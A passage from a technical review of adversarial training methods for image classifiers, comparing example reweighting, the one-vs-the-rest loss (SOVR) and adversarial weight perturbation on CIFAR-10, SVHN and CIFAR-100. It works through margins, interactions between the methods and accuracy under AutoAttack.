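$$\ell_{\mathrm{OVR}}=\ln\big(1+e^{-z_y}\big)+\sum_{k\ne y}\ln\big(1+e^{z_k}\big)$$

This one-vs-the-rest loss (OVR) treats the task as a separate yes-or-no question for each class. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between scores, while OVR pushes the true class's score above zero and every other score below zero. OVR is always at least as large as cross-entropy, and for random scores it is about four times as large.

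Their theorem compares the two losses in a simplified problem with a single image. Training moves the raw scores directly, without a network in between, and follows the gradient continuously from a start at zero. The example weight ω stays fixed, and t is the training time. For K classes and large t, the logit margins grow roughly as

$$m_{\mathrm{CE}}\approx\ln(K\omega t),\qquad m_{\mathrm{OVR}}\approx 2\ln(\omega t)$$

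so the ratio of the OVR margin to the cross-entropy margin approaches 2, whatever the example weights. The logarithm shows why reweighting is a blunt tool here. Doubling ω under cross-entropy adds only ln 2, or about 0.7, to the margin, however long training has run.

The OVR margin is twice the cross-entropy margin only in the limit, and the ratio approaches two slowly. With ten classes and ω = 1, the cross-entropy margin at t = 1,000 is 9.2 and the OVR margin is 13.8, a ratio of 1.5. Even at t = 1,000,000 the ratio is only 1.7. An example weight of 100 would also raise the cross-entropy margin at t = 1,000 to 13.8. The theorem also leaves out the attack and the trade-offs between images that share the same model weights. Still, when Kanai and colleagues ran adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with each loss, the OVR margin was 1.87 times the cross-entropy margin at the last epoch, and on other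 datasets the ratio was between 1.5 and 2.

A larger margin does not prove robustness, because doubling every score doubles the margin without changing any decision. Kanai and colleagues checked for this by comparing each margin with the size of the scores' gradients, which would also double. By that measure, most of the reweighting methods left more images at risk than AT did, while their own method generally left fewer.

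That method, switching one-vs-the-rest (SOVR), ranks the images in each batch by logit margin, applies the one-vs-the-rest (OVR) loss to those with the smallest margins and keeps cross-entropy for the rest. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, OVR covers 40% of the batch with a multiplier of 0.4. Extending OVR to more images enlarged the margins but widened the robust generalization gap, and accuracy under AutoAttack was highest at 40%. The table gives their results under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs.

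| Dataset and network | AT | GAIRAT | MAIL | EWAT | SOVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.0% | 37.7% | 39.6% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 51.9% | 41.8% | 43.3% | 51.6% | 53.1% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 45.6% | 37.6% | 41.2% | 47.6% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 23.7% | 19.8% | 16.7% | 23.5% | 24.3% |

EWAT avoids the collapse of GAIRAT and MAIL but clearly beats AT only on SVHN. SOVR gains between 0.6 and 2.9 points over AT, and it also helps when used with AWP. This supports the idea that hard images should be treated differently, though SOVR gives them a different loss as well as a different multiplier. On the larger network, SOVR reaches about the same robust accuracy as TRADES (52.9%), with slightly higher clean accuracy. Combining SOVR with TRADES gave 53.3%.

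### Do later reweighting methods survive AutoAttack?

Several groups have tried to keep the benefits of reweighting without the losses, including Atsague, Tian and Fakorede (2025) in *Adaptive Weight Assignment for Adversarial Training Based on Predicted Class Probabilities* and Zhang, Hong and Zhao with their memorization weights. The table compares each result under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10 to the baseline from the same experiment.

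| Method | Added to | Baseline | With reweighting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIR | AT | 51.90% | 51.94% | +0.04 |
| Memorization weights | AT | 52.51% | 53.92% | +1.41 |
| GAIRAT | TRADES | 53.00% | 48.71% | −4.29 |
| MAIL | TRADES | 53.00% | 52.81% | −0.19 |
| VIR | TRADES | 53.09% | 54.55% | +1.46 |
| Adaptive weight assignment | TRADES | 52.57% | 54.19% | +1.62 |
| Memorization weights | TRADES | 53.00% | 55.60% | +2.60 |
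| Adaptive weight assignment | MART | 51.40% | 52.34% | +0.94 |

The results for GAIRAT and MAIL with TRADES come from Zhang, Hong and Zhao. Both methods do less harm with TRADES than with AT, possibly because of where the example weight is applied. MAIL applies it only to the divergence penalty, so the full cross-entropy on clean images still pushes the model to keep its margins on easy images. GAIRAT applies it to the clean cross-entropy, which removes that pressure, and does more harm than MAIL. The two methods also compute their example weights differently, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

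VIR raises AT's accuracy by 5.4 points under PGD-100 but barely changes it under AutoAttack. When added to TRADES, VIR improved accuracy under AutoAttack on every dataset that Fakorede and colleagues tried. With ResNet-18, the gains were 2.7 points on CIFAR-10, 4.4 on SVHN, 1.4 on CIFAR-100 and 1.9 on Tiny ImageNet.

But VIR also strengthens the TRADES penalty for all images. With TRADES, it gives each image a weight of at least 1.6 and uses a penalty coefficient of 5, so once reweighting starts, every image has an effective coefficient of at least 8. The TRADES baselines used 6 on the larger network and 4 on ResNet-18. A larger coefficient raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy, and clean accuracy did fall, by 0.3 points on the larger network and 1.5 on ResNet-18.

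One of their test runs comes close to separating the two effects. With α_v lowered from 8 to 1, the example weights are nearly equal, since most lie just above 1.6 and even a badly misclassified image gets only about 2. This run on ResNet-18 reached 50.08% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.32% for TRADES and 51.03% for the full method. About two-thirds of the gain therefore remained with almost no reweighting, which leaves roughly one point for unequal weighting.

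Adaptive weight assignment has a similar problem. Atsague and colleagues observed that which classes get confused depends on the attack and its size, and concluded that one measure of difficulty is not enough. They take a network already trained with TRADES or MART and attack it with PGD-20 and C&W at two sizes, 0.051 and 0.061, both well above the usual 0.031. They average the network's confidence in its wrong predictions under attack, and do the same for clean images. The multiplier grows exponentially with the sum of these averages.

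As published, however, the algorithm computes one multiplier per batch and applies it to the whole divergence penalty, so all images in a batch count equally. The network that supplies the averages never changes, so the multiplier should vary little from batch to batch and act much like a larger β in TRADES. Training also starts from the finished TRADES network, which gives the new network a head start. Either the multiplier's similarity to a larger β or the head start could explain the gain of 1.62 points, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of reweighting individual images.

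Zhang, Hong and Zhao's memorization weights rest on a different premise, that atypical images, such as a frog of an unusual colour or a toy truck, hurt robustness when training pushes the network to memorise their attacked versions. Their method learns a codebook of 2,048 prototypes in the network's feature space from misclassified images, and measures the distance d from each image to the nearest prototype. The attacked version gets a weight of e^(−d/10) and the clean version e^(d/10), which are 0.61 and 1.65 at a distance of 5. The method therefore gives more weight to attacked images that resemble common mistakes, and to clean images that don't.

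The TRADES result is the clearest evidence that unequal example weights can help. The coefficient stays at 6, the multiplier on the penalty is never above 1, and the multiplier on the clean loss is never below 1, so a stronger penalty cannot explain the 2.6-point gain. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.37% to 85.07%. The evidence with AT is weaker because the method also adds a clean cross-entropy term that AT lacks, with a fifth of the total coefficient. Zhang, Hong and Zhao left designing an attack aimed at the codebook for future work.

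## Where can example weights enter a training step that also perturbs the model weights?

Example weights can enter the training step at three points: the attack on the inputs, the choice of the weight perturbation v, and the final update. They normally don't affect the input attack. Most reweighting methods favour hard examples in the final update. But experiments by Yu and colleagues suggest that easy examples should determine v, so using the same example weights for v and the update may be counterproductive.

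### The three entry points

PGD attacks each image separately and uses only the sign of the gradient, so multiplying an image's loss by 0.1 or 10 produces the same altered image. Fakorede and colleagues run VIR's input attack on the unweighted loss and compute the example weights afterwards, because the weights depend on the altered image. An example weight could affect the attack only if it varied with the pixels and PGD differentiated through it, or if it set the size of the allowed change.

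The choice of v and the final update can use different example weights. Let a_i be the example weights that determine v, and b_i those in the final update. For a batch of m altered images, and with one limit on the whole network for simplicity,

$$v=\gamma\|w\|\,\frac{G_a}{\|G_a\|},\quad G_a=\frac1m\sum_i a_i\nabla\ell_i(w),\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac1m\sum_i b_i\nabla\ell_i(w+v)$$

AWP sets every a_i (an example's weight in computing the perturbation v) and every b_i (its weight in the update) to 1. Doubling every a_i leaves v unchanged, but doubling every b_i doubles the update. This difference matters for VIR, whose example weights for AT can fall below 0.03. If those weights were used as both a_i and b_i, the update would shrink while v kept its full length.

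When a_i = b_i, v is approximately the worst perturbation for the loss that the update then reduces, as in AWP. When they differ, the loss L_b in the final update changes by roughly

$$L_b(w+v)-L_b(w)\;\approx\;\gamma\,\|w\|\,\|G_b\|\cos\varphi$$

where G_b is the gradient with the example weights b_i, and φ is the angle between G_a and G_b. With equal example weights the cosine is 1, and this term is the sharpness. With very different ones the cosine can be negative, and v then lowers the loss that AWP would have it raise.

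MART-AWP uses example weights in the final update and probably also in choosing the perturbation v. In the final update, its factor 1 − p_y(x) is computed with the network at w+v. By default, v is chosen in a single ascent step starting from zero, so any example weights used in that step are computed with the network at w.

GAIRAT and VIR don't perturb the model weights, and they compute their example weights at w. Someone who adds AWP to them has to decide whether to recompute the example weights at w+v. For GAIRAT, this would add a lot of computation, because counting the PGD steps at w+v takes a second input attack, while the count at w comes from the attack that training already runs.

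### When reweighting begins

Reweighting methods start only once the network can distinguish hard images from easy ones. VIR follows GAIRAT's schedule and starts at epoch 76 of 115, just after the first cut in the learning rate. AWP doesn't need such a long delay, because its perturbation doesn't depend on a ranking of the examples. If someone added AWP to VIR from the start, it would act alone for 75 epochs and together with reweighting for the last 40. Robust overfitting typically sets in soon after the first cut in the learning rate, so the two methods would overlap when AWP matters most.

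The delay also affects how to interpret results at the best checkpoint. In Wu and colleagues' AT run, robustness peaked three epochs after the cut. If a joint method peaked that early, its best checkpoint would reflect only a few epochs of reweighting.

### Which examples cause robust overfitting?

Yu and colleagues found that computing the weight perturbation v from small-loss examples alone stops robust overfitting, while computing it from large-loss examples does not and also lowers robustness. They tested loss bands one unit wide, from 0–1 up to 4–5, and ranges from zero to an upper limit between 0.5 and 3.

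The same group then looked for the cause of robust overfitting without using weight perturbation. In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) trained networks with input bounds from 0 to 10/255. Weak attacks produced mostly small-loss examples and no robust overfitting, while strong attacks produced a mixture of small and large losses, and the networks overfitted. Removing small-loss examples from the start of training eliminated the overfitting. The network still overfitted when the researchers instead removed large-loss examples at around epoch 100.

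Most of the damage came from examples whose loss became small only after the learning rate fell at epoch 100. Yu and colleagues suggest that the attack is too weak for these examples once the network is more robust.

But dropping each image once its loss is small also limits how closely the network fits any image, which could reduce overfitting by itself. The diagnosis is also disputed. Yu and colleagues note that Dong and colleagues blamed large-loss examples instead in a study of memorisation.

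These results are compatible with reweighting in the final update. The GAIRAT paper also blamed the easy images for robust overfitting and gave them less weight. Removing small-loss examples is an extreme form of that remedy, with b_i = 0. A conflict arises if the same example weights also determine v, because hard examples then control the perturbation. How much harm this does is uncertain, since Yu and colleagues either included an example fully or left it out, and graded example weights might behave differently.

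### A calculation with two examples

The classifier from the earlier worked example, which has one model weight, shows the conflict. Here w = 1, γ = 0.1, the learning rate is 1, and there is no input attack. Example A has x = 2 and y = +1. The classifier labels it correctly, with a loss of 0.127 and a slope in w of −0.238. Example B has x = 1 and y = −1. The classifier mislabels it, with a loss of 1.313 and a slope in w of +0.731.

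The average slope is +0.246, so AWP raises w by the maximum allowed, v = +0.1. The hard example, B, determines the direction because its slope is about three times as steep as A's. Suppose reweighting gives B an example weight of 1.5 and A one of 0.5. The average slope roughly doubles to +0.489. The perturbation stays at +0.1, but B has more influence on its direction. The direction would reverse only if A's example weight were more than three times B's, and reweighting has made it a third of B's.

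Keeping only the small-loss example, A, reverses the direction of the perturbation to v = −0.1, because A's loss rises when w falls. In the table, both examples count equally in the final update.

| Examples that determine v | v | Loss of A at w+v | Loss of B at w+v | Slope of A | Slope of B | w after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AT) | 0 | 0.127 | 1.313 | −0.238 | +0.731 | 0.754 |
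| A and B (AWP) | +0.1 | 0.105 | 1.387 | −0.200 | +0.750 | 0.725 |
| A only | −0.1 | 0.153 | 1.241 | −0.284 | +0.711 | 0.786 |

The choice of v therefore changes how much each example influences the update, even when the examples have equal weights. AWP makes A's slope about 16% shallower, whereas perturbing on A alone makes it 19% steeper. Perturbing on A alone also lowers the average loss of the two examples from 0.720 to 0.697. This is the negative-cosine case, where v is no longer a worst case for the loss that training reduces.

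MART's factor also changes with v. At w it is 0.119 for A and 0.731 for B, a ratio of 6.1. The ratio rises to 7.5 at the weights perturbed by AWP and falls to 5.0 when v is chosen from A alone. Computing the factor at w+v therefore shifts the weighting further toward whichever example v already favors. This example exaggerates the effect because γ is ten times the largest value in Wu and colleagues' main comparisons.

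The classifier cannot memorise anything with only one model weight, so we cannot use the calculation to explain why computing the weight perturbation from small-loss examples prevents robust overfitting.

### Robust weight perturbation

Robust weight perturbation sets a_i to 1 if the loss of an attacked image is at or below a threshold c_min, and to 0 otherwise. Every b_i remains 1. The algorithm that Yu and colleagues give for one batch is, in outline:

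```
x' = PGD-10 attack on each image, at w
v = 0
repeat up to 10 times:
    small = images whose loss at w + v is at most c_min
    if small is empty: stop
    v = v + gradient in v of the loss on small
    v = γ * norm(w) * v / norm(v)
h = gradient of the average loss on ALL images, at w + v
w = (w + v) - η * h - v
```

The threshold is 1.7 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 4.0 for CIFAR-100. A threshold of zero gives AT, and an infinite one gives AWP with several ascent steps. Early in training, most losses exceed the threshold, so the method usually doesn't perturb the weights. This delays perturbation without setting a fixed starting epoch.

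The threshold determines which images influence v, but v does not shrink as fewer images qualify. The algorithm rescales v to full length at every step, so one qualifying image in a batch of 128 produces as long a perturbation as 128 qualifying images would. The extra steps also take time, because a batch can need 21 passes instead of AWP's 12.

A loss of 1.7 corresponds to a probability of 0.18 for the true class, so examples with losses below 1.7 can include images that the attack pushes just across the decision boundary. For example, if the true class has a probability of 0.30 and a rival has 0.35, the network misclassifies the image, but its loss is only 1.20. Some images near the boundary can therefore receive a large example weight in the final update and still be used to compute v. MAIL and the threshold conflict most on images that the attack pushes far into the wrong class, which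 MAIL weights heavily but the threshold excludes from the computation of v.

With PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust weight perturbation reached 58.55% accuracy under PGD-20 at the best checkpoint, compared with 55.54% for AWP. The gain was 1.66 points on SVHN but only 0.28 on CIFAR-100, about the size of the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, the loss threshold of 4.0 corresponds to a probability of 0.018 for the true class, so most images probably qualify and the method differs little from AWP.

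Yu and colleagues used AutoAttack on WideResNet-34-10 but did not report AutoAttack results for ResNet-18, so it is unknown how much of ResNet-18's three-point gain on CIFAR-10 would remain under that attack.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT with AWP | 85.67% | 58.57% | 55.78% | 53.63% |
| AT with robust weight perturbation | 86.86% | 62.87% | 56.62% | 54.61% |
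| TRADES-AWP | 84.55% | 59.20% | 55.92% | 55.32% |
| TRADES with robust weight perturbation | 86.14% | 60.45% | 58.07% | 57.20% |

With AT, the gain over AWP falls by more than three quarters, from 4.30 points under PGD-20 to 0.98 under AutoAttack. With TRADES, it rises from 1.25 points to 1.88. Clean accuracy rises by more than a point in both cases.

Yu and colleagues argue that gains across so many attacks rule out gradient masking. Robust weight perturbation does bring some real improvement under AutoAttack, but with AT most of its gain under PGD is specific to PGD. Its accuracy is 6.3 points lower under C&W than under PGD-20, compared with 2.8 points for AWP and 1.0 for AT alone.

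Even the remaining point with AT may not come from selecting examples, because γ may have differed between the methods. Yu and colleagues set γ to 0.01 for AT with robust weight perturbation but used the original settings for AWP. In Wu and colleagues' main comparison, the setting for this network was 0.005. Kanai and colleagues used 0.01 in a different set-up and obtained 55.0% for AT with ordinary AWP, slightly more than the 54.61% here. With TRADES, γ was 0.005 for both methods, so that comparison is better evidence for selection.

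The choice of threshold might also slightly inflate the gains, because Yu and colleagues tested several on CIFAR-10 and adopted 1.7, the value with the highest test robustness. However, a wide range of thresholds outperformed both AT and AWP on ResNet-18 under PGD-20, so the gain there doesn't depend on that exact value.

### Minimum-loss-constrained training

*Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* proposes a general scheme, minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), based on its diagnosis of robust overfitting. The network learns from large-loss examples as usual, and MLCAT raises the loss of any example whose loss is below a minimum, ℓ_min. This minimum is 1.5 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 4.0 for CIFAR-100.

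One version uses weight perturbation to raise the loss. Like robust weight perturbation, it computes v from small-loss examples alone. Its published algorithm then evaluates the loss of those examples at w+v and the loss of large-loss examples at w, while robust weight perturbation evaluates the whole batch at w+v.

The other version uses no weight perturbation and multiplies each small loss ℓ_i by ℓ_min/ℓ_i, which raises it to 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Training has to treat the multiplier as a constant, because otherwise the gradient would be zero. This reweights examples in the final update, but it favours easy ones. In a two-class problem, an image with a confidence of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01 and gets an example weight of about 149. The gradient of ordinary cross-entropy with respect to its logit margin has a magnitude of only 0.01, and the multiplier raises this to 1.49.

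The table gives the best-checkpoint accuracies that Yu and colleagues report for the two versions, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset and network | Attack | AT | Loss scaling | Weight perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD-20 | 52.29% | 56.90% | 58.48% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 47.99% | 28.12% | 50.70% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | PGD-20 | 55.57% | 64.73% | 62.50% |
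| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | AutoAttack | 52.13% | 35.00% | 54.65% |
| SVHN, WideResNet-34-10 | PGD-20 | 55.72% | 78.96% | 63.18% |
| SVHN, WideResNet-34-10 | AutoAttack | 48.00% | 34.66% | 54.29% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | PGD-20 | 28.01% | 20.09% | 31.27% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 23.61% | 13.41% | 25.66% |

Loss scaling almost eliminated robust overfitting. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, PGD-20 accuracy fell by only 0.03 points between the best and last checkpoints, but AutoAttack accuracy was about 20 points lower than with AT. Preventing robust overfitting therefore doesn't guarantee robustness. GAIRAT favours hard images and loss scaling favours easy ones, yet both raise PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 and lower AutoAttack accuracy. Very unequal example weights in the final update seem risky whether they favour hard or easy images.

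Yu and colleagues attribute the collapse to sensitivity to attacks that rescale the network's raw scores, the same weakness Hitaj and colleagues found in GAIRAT. Yu's group says it built the loss-scaling version only to test its explanation of robust overfitting.

The weight perturbation version improves on AT in every row, although its gain on CIFAR-10 is less than half as large under AutoAttack as under PGD. Subtracting v instead of adding it lowers the small losses, but the network still overfitted and was less robust. Raising ℓ_min above 1.5 also reduced robustness on CIFAR-10 and could make training collapse.

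*Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) reports that at epoch 200, a ResNet-18 trained with this version gave the true class an average probability of only about 0.4 on its training images, and only 20% of those images had a loss below 0.5. Adding a cross-entropy term on clean images raised clean accuracy and the share of training images with small losses, but lowered robust accuracy. These results are consistent with the view that weight perturbation works by limiting how closely the network fits easy examples.

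### Later selective variants

*Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) varies the size of the weight perturbation by layer to prevent the sudden collapse that can occur in training with a one-step attack. This changes how far each layer may move but not which images determine v, so it could in principle work with any choice of example weights.

Jiang and Chiang (2024), in *Geometry-Aware Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, address the conflict over examples more directly. They found that GAIRAT ends in a sharp region of the weight loss landscape, so they combined its distance measure with weight perturbation. Their method gives more importance in the choice of v to images that are close to the decision boundary but still have a small adversarial loss. Their public code uses ten perturbation steps and, in its example run for AT, a warm-up of five epochs, compared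 with 75 for VIR.

Jiang and Chiang also compared the selective methods with AWP under AutoAttack. The figures below are for AT with an L-infinity bound, apparently on WideResNet-34-10.

| Added to AT | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.67% | 27.71% | 50.23% |
| AWP | 54.64% | 29.99% | 55.83% |
| Robust weight perturbation | 55.53% | 30.30% | 54.28% |
| MLCAT with weight perturbation | 53.45% | 29.49% | 53.47% |
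| Geometry-aware weight perturbation | 56.28% | 30.91% | 56.01% |

Robust weight perturbation scores 0.9 points higher than AWP on CIFAR-10, close to the difference reported in the paper that introduced it, but 1.6 points lower on SVHN. MLCAT does worse than AWP on all three datasets. Using a loss cutoff to choose which examples influence v therefore does not reliably improve on letting every example influence it.

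The geometry-aware method has the highest accuracy in each column, but Jiang and Chiang, who proposed it, had more reason to tune it than the other methods. Its lead over AWP ranges from 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 to 0.2 on SVHN. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy under AutoAttack is slightly lower than AWP's, at 50.01% compared with 50.16%. Jiang and Chiang acknowledged in their replies to reviewers that they had no theoretical explanation for why the method should improve robustness.

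## Do the gains from weight perturbation and reweighting add up?

Under AutoAttack, the gains add up almost exactly in four of the five comparisons below, with an interaction within half a point of zero. In the fifth, MART, the interaction is +1.69 points because AWP makes up for robustness that MART loses on its own. But none of the other four changes only the example weights, since two use a different loss function and two change the size of the attack on each image. The papers that introduced MAIL and VIR report no runs of either method with AWP.

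### The four-way comparison

Testing whether two gains add takes four networks: one trained with neither method, one with AWP alone, one with the second method alone and one with both. Write R₀, R_A, R_E and R_AE for their robust accuracies. The interaction is the gain from both methods minus the sum of the separate gains:

$$I=(R_{AE}-R_0)-(R_A-R_0)-(R_E-R_0)=R_{AE}-R_A-R_E+R_0$$

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports results for AT and MART, each with and without AWP, on WideResNet-34-10. Accuracy under PGD-20 was 56.10% for AT, 58.14% for AT with AWP, 58.56% for MART and 60.68% for MART with AWP. Compared with AT, AWP alone adds 2.04 points and MART alone adds 2.46. Together they add 4.58 points, 0.08 more than the sum of their separate gains.

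Rearranging the formula shows that the interaction is also the difference between AWP's gain with the second method and its gain without it:

$$I=(R_{AE}-R_E)-(R_A-R_0)$$

Adding a reweighting method to AWP helps only if the method's own gain plus the interaction is above zero, so an interaction of zero isn't enough to make the combination worth using. If the reweighting method lowers robust accuracy by 5 points on its own, the interaction must exceed +5 points for the combination to beat AWP alone.

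We might expect some pairs of gains to add, because test robustness equals training robustness minus the robust generalization gap. AWP mainly narrows the gap, while Kanai and colleagues describe their loss-switching method, SOVR, as mainly improving the fit to the training images. The gains would add exactly if each method changed only its own term, but AWP also lowers training robustness, and a method that improves the fit can widen the gap.

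Gains should overlap when both methods reduce robust overfitting, because neither can prevent a decline that the other has already prevented. In the original MART experiment, MART's lead over AT was about two points larger at the last checkpoint than at the best checkpoint. If AWP had stopped the late decline in both the AT and MART networks, the interaction would have been about two points lower at the last checkpoint than at the best. The comparisons by Wu's and Kanai's groups use best checkpoints, where this overlap matters less.

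### Five interactions under AutoAttack

Three papers provide all four networks for at least one pair of methods. Two are already named above. The third, *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (Fakorede, Atsague and Tian, 2024), combines AWP with two rules, MWPB and SDWPB, that give each image its own attack size. TSOVR, from Kanai and colleagues, combines SOVR with TRADES, so its starting point is TRADES instead of AT. All the networks are WideResNet-34-10 trained on CIFAR-10.

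| Second method | Neither method | AWP alone | Second method alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 52.60% | 54.04% | 51.10% | 54.23% | +1.69 |
| SOVR | 51.9% | 55.0% | 53.1% | 56.03% | −0.17 |
| TSOVR | 52.9% | 55.6% | 53.3% | 56.4% | +0.4 |
| MWPB | 51.92% | 53.92% | 54.16% | 56.02% | −0.14 |
| SDWPB | 51.92% | 53.92% | 54.08% | 56.22% | +0.14 |

An interaction is less certain than any of the accuracies used to calculate it, because it combines the random errors of four networks. If each accuracy has a standard deviation s over n independent runs, the standard error of the interaction is 2s/√n. Wu and colleagues report only that their standard deviations over five runs are below 0.40, so the standard error of the interaction for MART is below 0.36 points. For the MWPB and SDWPB rows, with three runs and standard deviations below 0.3, it is below 0.35 points.

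Kanai and colleagues report a standard deviation for each method. In the SOVR row, these are 0.5 for AT, 0.2 for AT with AWP, 0.2 for SOVR and 0.07 for SOVR with AWP, and the standard error of the interaction is 0.33. In the TSOVR row, the corresponding standard deviations are 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, and the standard error of the interaction is 0.32.

Only MART's interaction is therefore clearly different from zero. The last four are consistent with zero, but also with a real interaction of half a point or more in either direction, particularly since three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

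### Does AWP work especially well with MART?

MART is the only method in the table that uses example weights in the usual sense. It multiplies its divergence penalty by one minus the model's confidence in the true class. The next table gives MART's gain over AT, first when neither network uses AWP and then when both do. The last column gives the interaction when TRADES, which has no example weights, replaces MART.

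| Attack | MART's gain without AWP | MART's gain with AWP | Interaction for MART | Interaction for TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | −0.15 | +1.08 | +1.23 | +1.03 |
| PGD-20 | +2.46 | +2.54 | +0.08 | +0.90 |
| PGD-100 | +2.09 | +1.38 | −0.71 | +0.90 |
| C&W | +0.39 | +0.41 | +0.02 | +1.10 |
| SPSA | −2.50 | +0.10 | +2.60 | +1.50 |
| AutoAttack | −1.50 | +0.19 | +1.69 | +1.65 |

Under AutoAttack, MART without AWP is 1.50 points less robust than AT. When both use AWP, MART is 0.19 points ahead, which is well within the noise. The interaction is therefore +1.69 points, nearly all of it because AWP removes MART's deficit. Someone who already uses AT with AWP would gain almost nothing by switching to MART-AWP, and would do better with TRADES-AWP, which scores 56.17%.

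The SPSA results suggest that part of MART's deficit comes from misleading gradients, and that AWP makes them less misleading. SPSA uses only the network's outputs, so it should be a much weaker attack than PGD. AT's accuracy is 5.3 points higher against SPSA than against PGD-20, but MART's is only 0.3 points higher, which means that PGD-20 misses many adversarial examples for MART. With AWP, MART's difference grows to 2.1 points. But PGD-20 still overstates the robustness of MART-AWP by 6.5 points relative to AutoAttack, compared with 3.1 points for TRADES-AWP.

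The number of PGD steps also affects the interaction. Going from 20 to 100 steps lowers the accuracy of AT with AWP by 0.2 points but that of MART-AWP by 1.4, so the interaction changes from about zero to −0.71. The table's rows may also describe different checkpoints.

### The interaction may come from the divergence term

Under AutoAttack, AWP adds 3.09 points to TRADES and 3.13 to MART, but only 1.44 to AT. The interaction is therefore nearly the same for TRADES (+1.65) as for MART (+1.69). Both methods penalize the divergence between clean and attacked predictions, so MART's unequal example weights are not needed to explain why AWP helps MART more than it helps AT.

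With TRADES instead of AT as the baseline, the interaction for MART is only +0.04. MART is about two points less robust than TRADES whether or not both use AWP. This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the example weights, because the two methods also differ in their classification loss and training attack. The missing control is MART with the factor 1 − p_y(x) set to 1, trained with and without AWP.

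The result also depends heavily on one small number, AWP's gain of 1.44 points on AT. Later experiments found gains between 1.45 and 3.1 points for AT on the same network, while the gain on TRADES stayed close to 3. If AWP added 3.1 points to AT in Wu and colleagues' set-up, as it did in Kanai and colleagues', MART's interaction would be about zero. With the gain of 2.0 points that Fakorede and colleagues measured, it would be 1.1. (These figures mix results from different papers, so they indicate how sensitive the interaction is and are not new estimates of it.)

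The effect of MART alone also varies between experiments. On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10, it lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 1.5 points in Kanai and colleagues' experiment, by 0.7 in the VIR paper and by 0.8 in the 2024 paper on attack sizes. On a slightly smaller network, Wang and colleagues, who introduced MAIL, found that MART raised it by 2.9 points, from an AT baseline of only 48.46%. With ResNet-18, Kanai and colleagues found gains of 1.3 points on SVHN and 0.2 on CIFAR-100. The large positive interaction may not carry over to settings where MART doesn't lower accuracy, because AWP has no drop to reverse there.

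### SOVR with AWP

SOVR applies the one-vs-the-rest loss only to the hardest images in each batch, so it treats them differently more by changing the loss than by weighting examples. It also behaves differently from GAIRAT and MAIL under attack. On WideResNet-34-10, SOVR lowered accuracy under PGD-100 from 55.1% to 54.5% but raised it under AutoAttack. A four-way test with PGD alone would therefore have started from a small drop in accuracy instead of a gain.

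SOVR raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.2 points when added to AT and by 1.03 points when added to AT with AWP, so it still helps once AWP is in place. The second gain has a standard error of about 0.12 points, so it is unlikely to come from chance variation between runs. SOVR lowers clean accuracy by 0.6 points without AWP and by 0.9 points with it.

Kanai and colleagues used the SOVR loss both to choose the weight perturbation v and to update the model weights. Because the one-vs-the-rest loss is usually larger than cross-entropy, hard images probably influenced v more than they do under ordinary AWP. The experiments with small-loss examples suggest that this extra influence could be harmful, but SOVR kept nearly all of its gain. SOVR leaves the easy images at full weight, unlike the runs that computed v from large-loss examples alone.

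Two differences between the runs complicate the interaction. The first is that Kanai and colleagues switched to the TRADES-AWP training set-up when they added AWP to AT and to SOVR. If the switch affects both losses equally, its effect cancels in the interaction; otherwise, the interaction is off by the difference.

Second, more careful tuning may have favoured the combination and made the interaction look slightly less negative than it is. SOVR has two settings, the share of images that receive the one-vs-the-rest loss and the multiplier on that loss. Kanai and colleagues ran a grid search over both for the combination with AWP, but only a coarse search for SOVR alone on this network, to limit computation. They used a share of 30% without AWP and 40% with it, and a multiplier of 0.4 in both cases.

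Giving this loss a larger share makes some sense with AWP, because AWP narrows the robust generalization gap that a larger share widens. The retuned values are consistent with this explanation, but they don't confirm it, because the difference between 30% and 40% is too small and the search without AWP was too coarse.

### TSOVR with AWP treats every image alike

TSOVR replaces the clean cross-entropy in TRADES with the SOVR loss and keeps the divergence penalty unchanged. It improves robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.4 points without AWP and by 0.8 points with it. TSOVR with AWP reaches 56.4%, the highest robust accuracy in the table of interactions. TRADES and its AWP version follow the same general set-up, so this comparison is not affected by the change in set-up that affects SOVR.

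However, TSOVR's settings changed much more than SOVR's did. Without AWP, TSOVR applies the one-vs-the-rest loss to the hardest 20% of each batch, with a multiplier of 0.8. With AWP, it applies the loss to the whole batch, with a multiplier of 1.2. No image is then trained with cross-entropy, so the method no longer distinguishes hard images from easy ones.

The interaction of +0.4 therefore compares a method that selects images with one that doesn't. It supports combining AWP with the one-vs-the-rest loss, but it can't show that AWP and unequal treatment of examples work well together. The search might even be weak evidence against unequal treatment here, since it covered smaller shares and Kanai and colleagues chose the full batch, though the differences between the candidates may have been small.

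Only one of the two tests by Kanai's group, the one with SOVR, bears on whether focusing on hard images still helps with AWP. It indicates that this focus helps by about one point when combined with a loss that enlarges logit margins.

### Giving each image its own attack size

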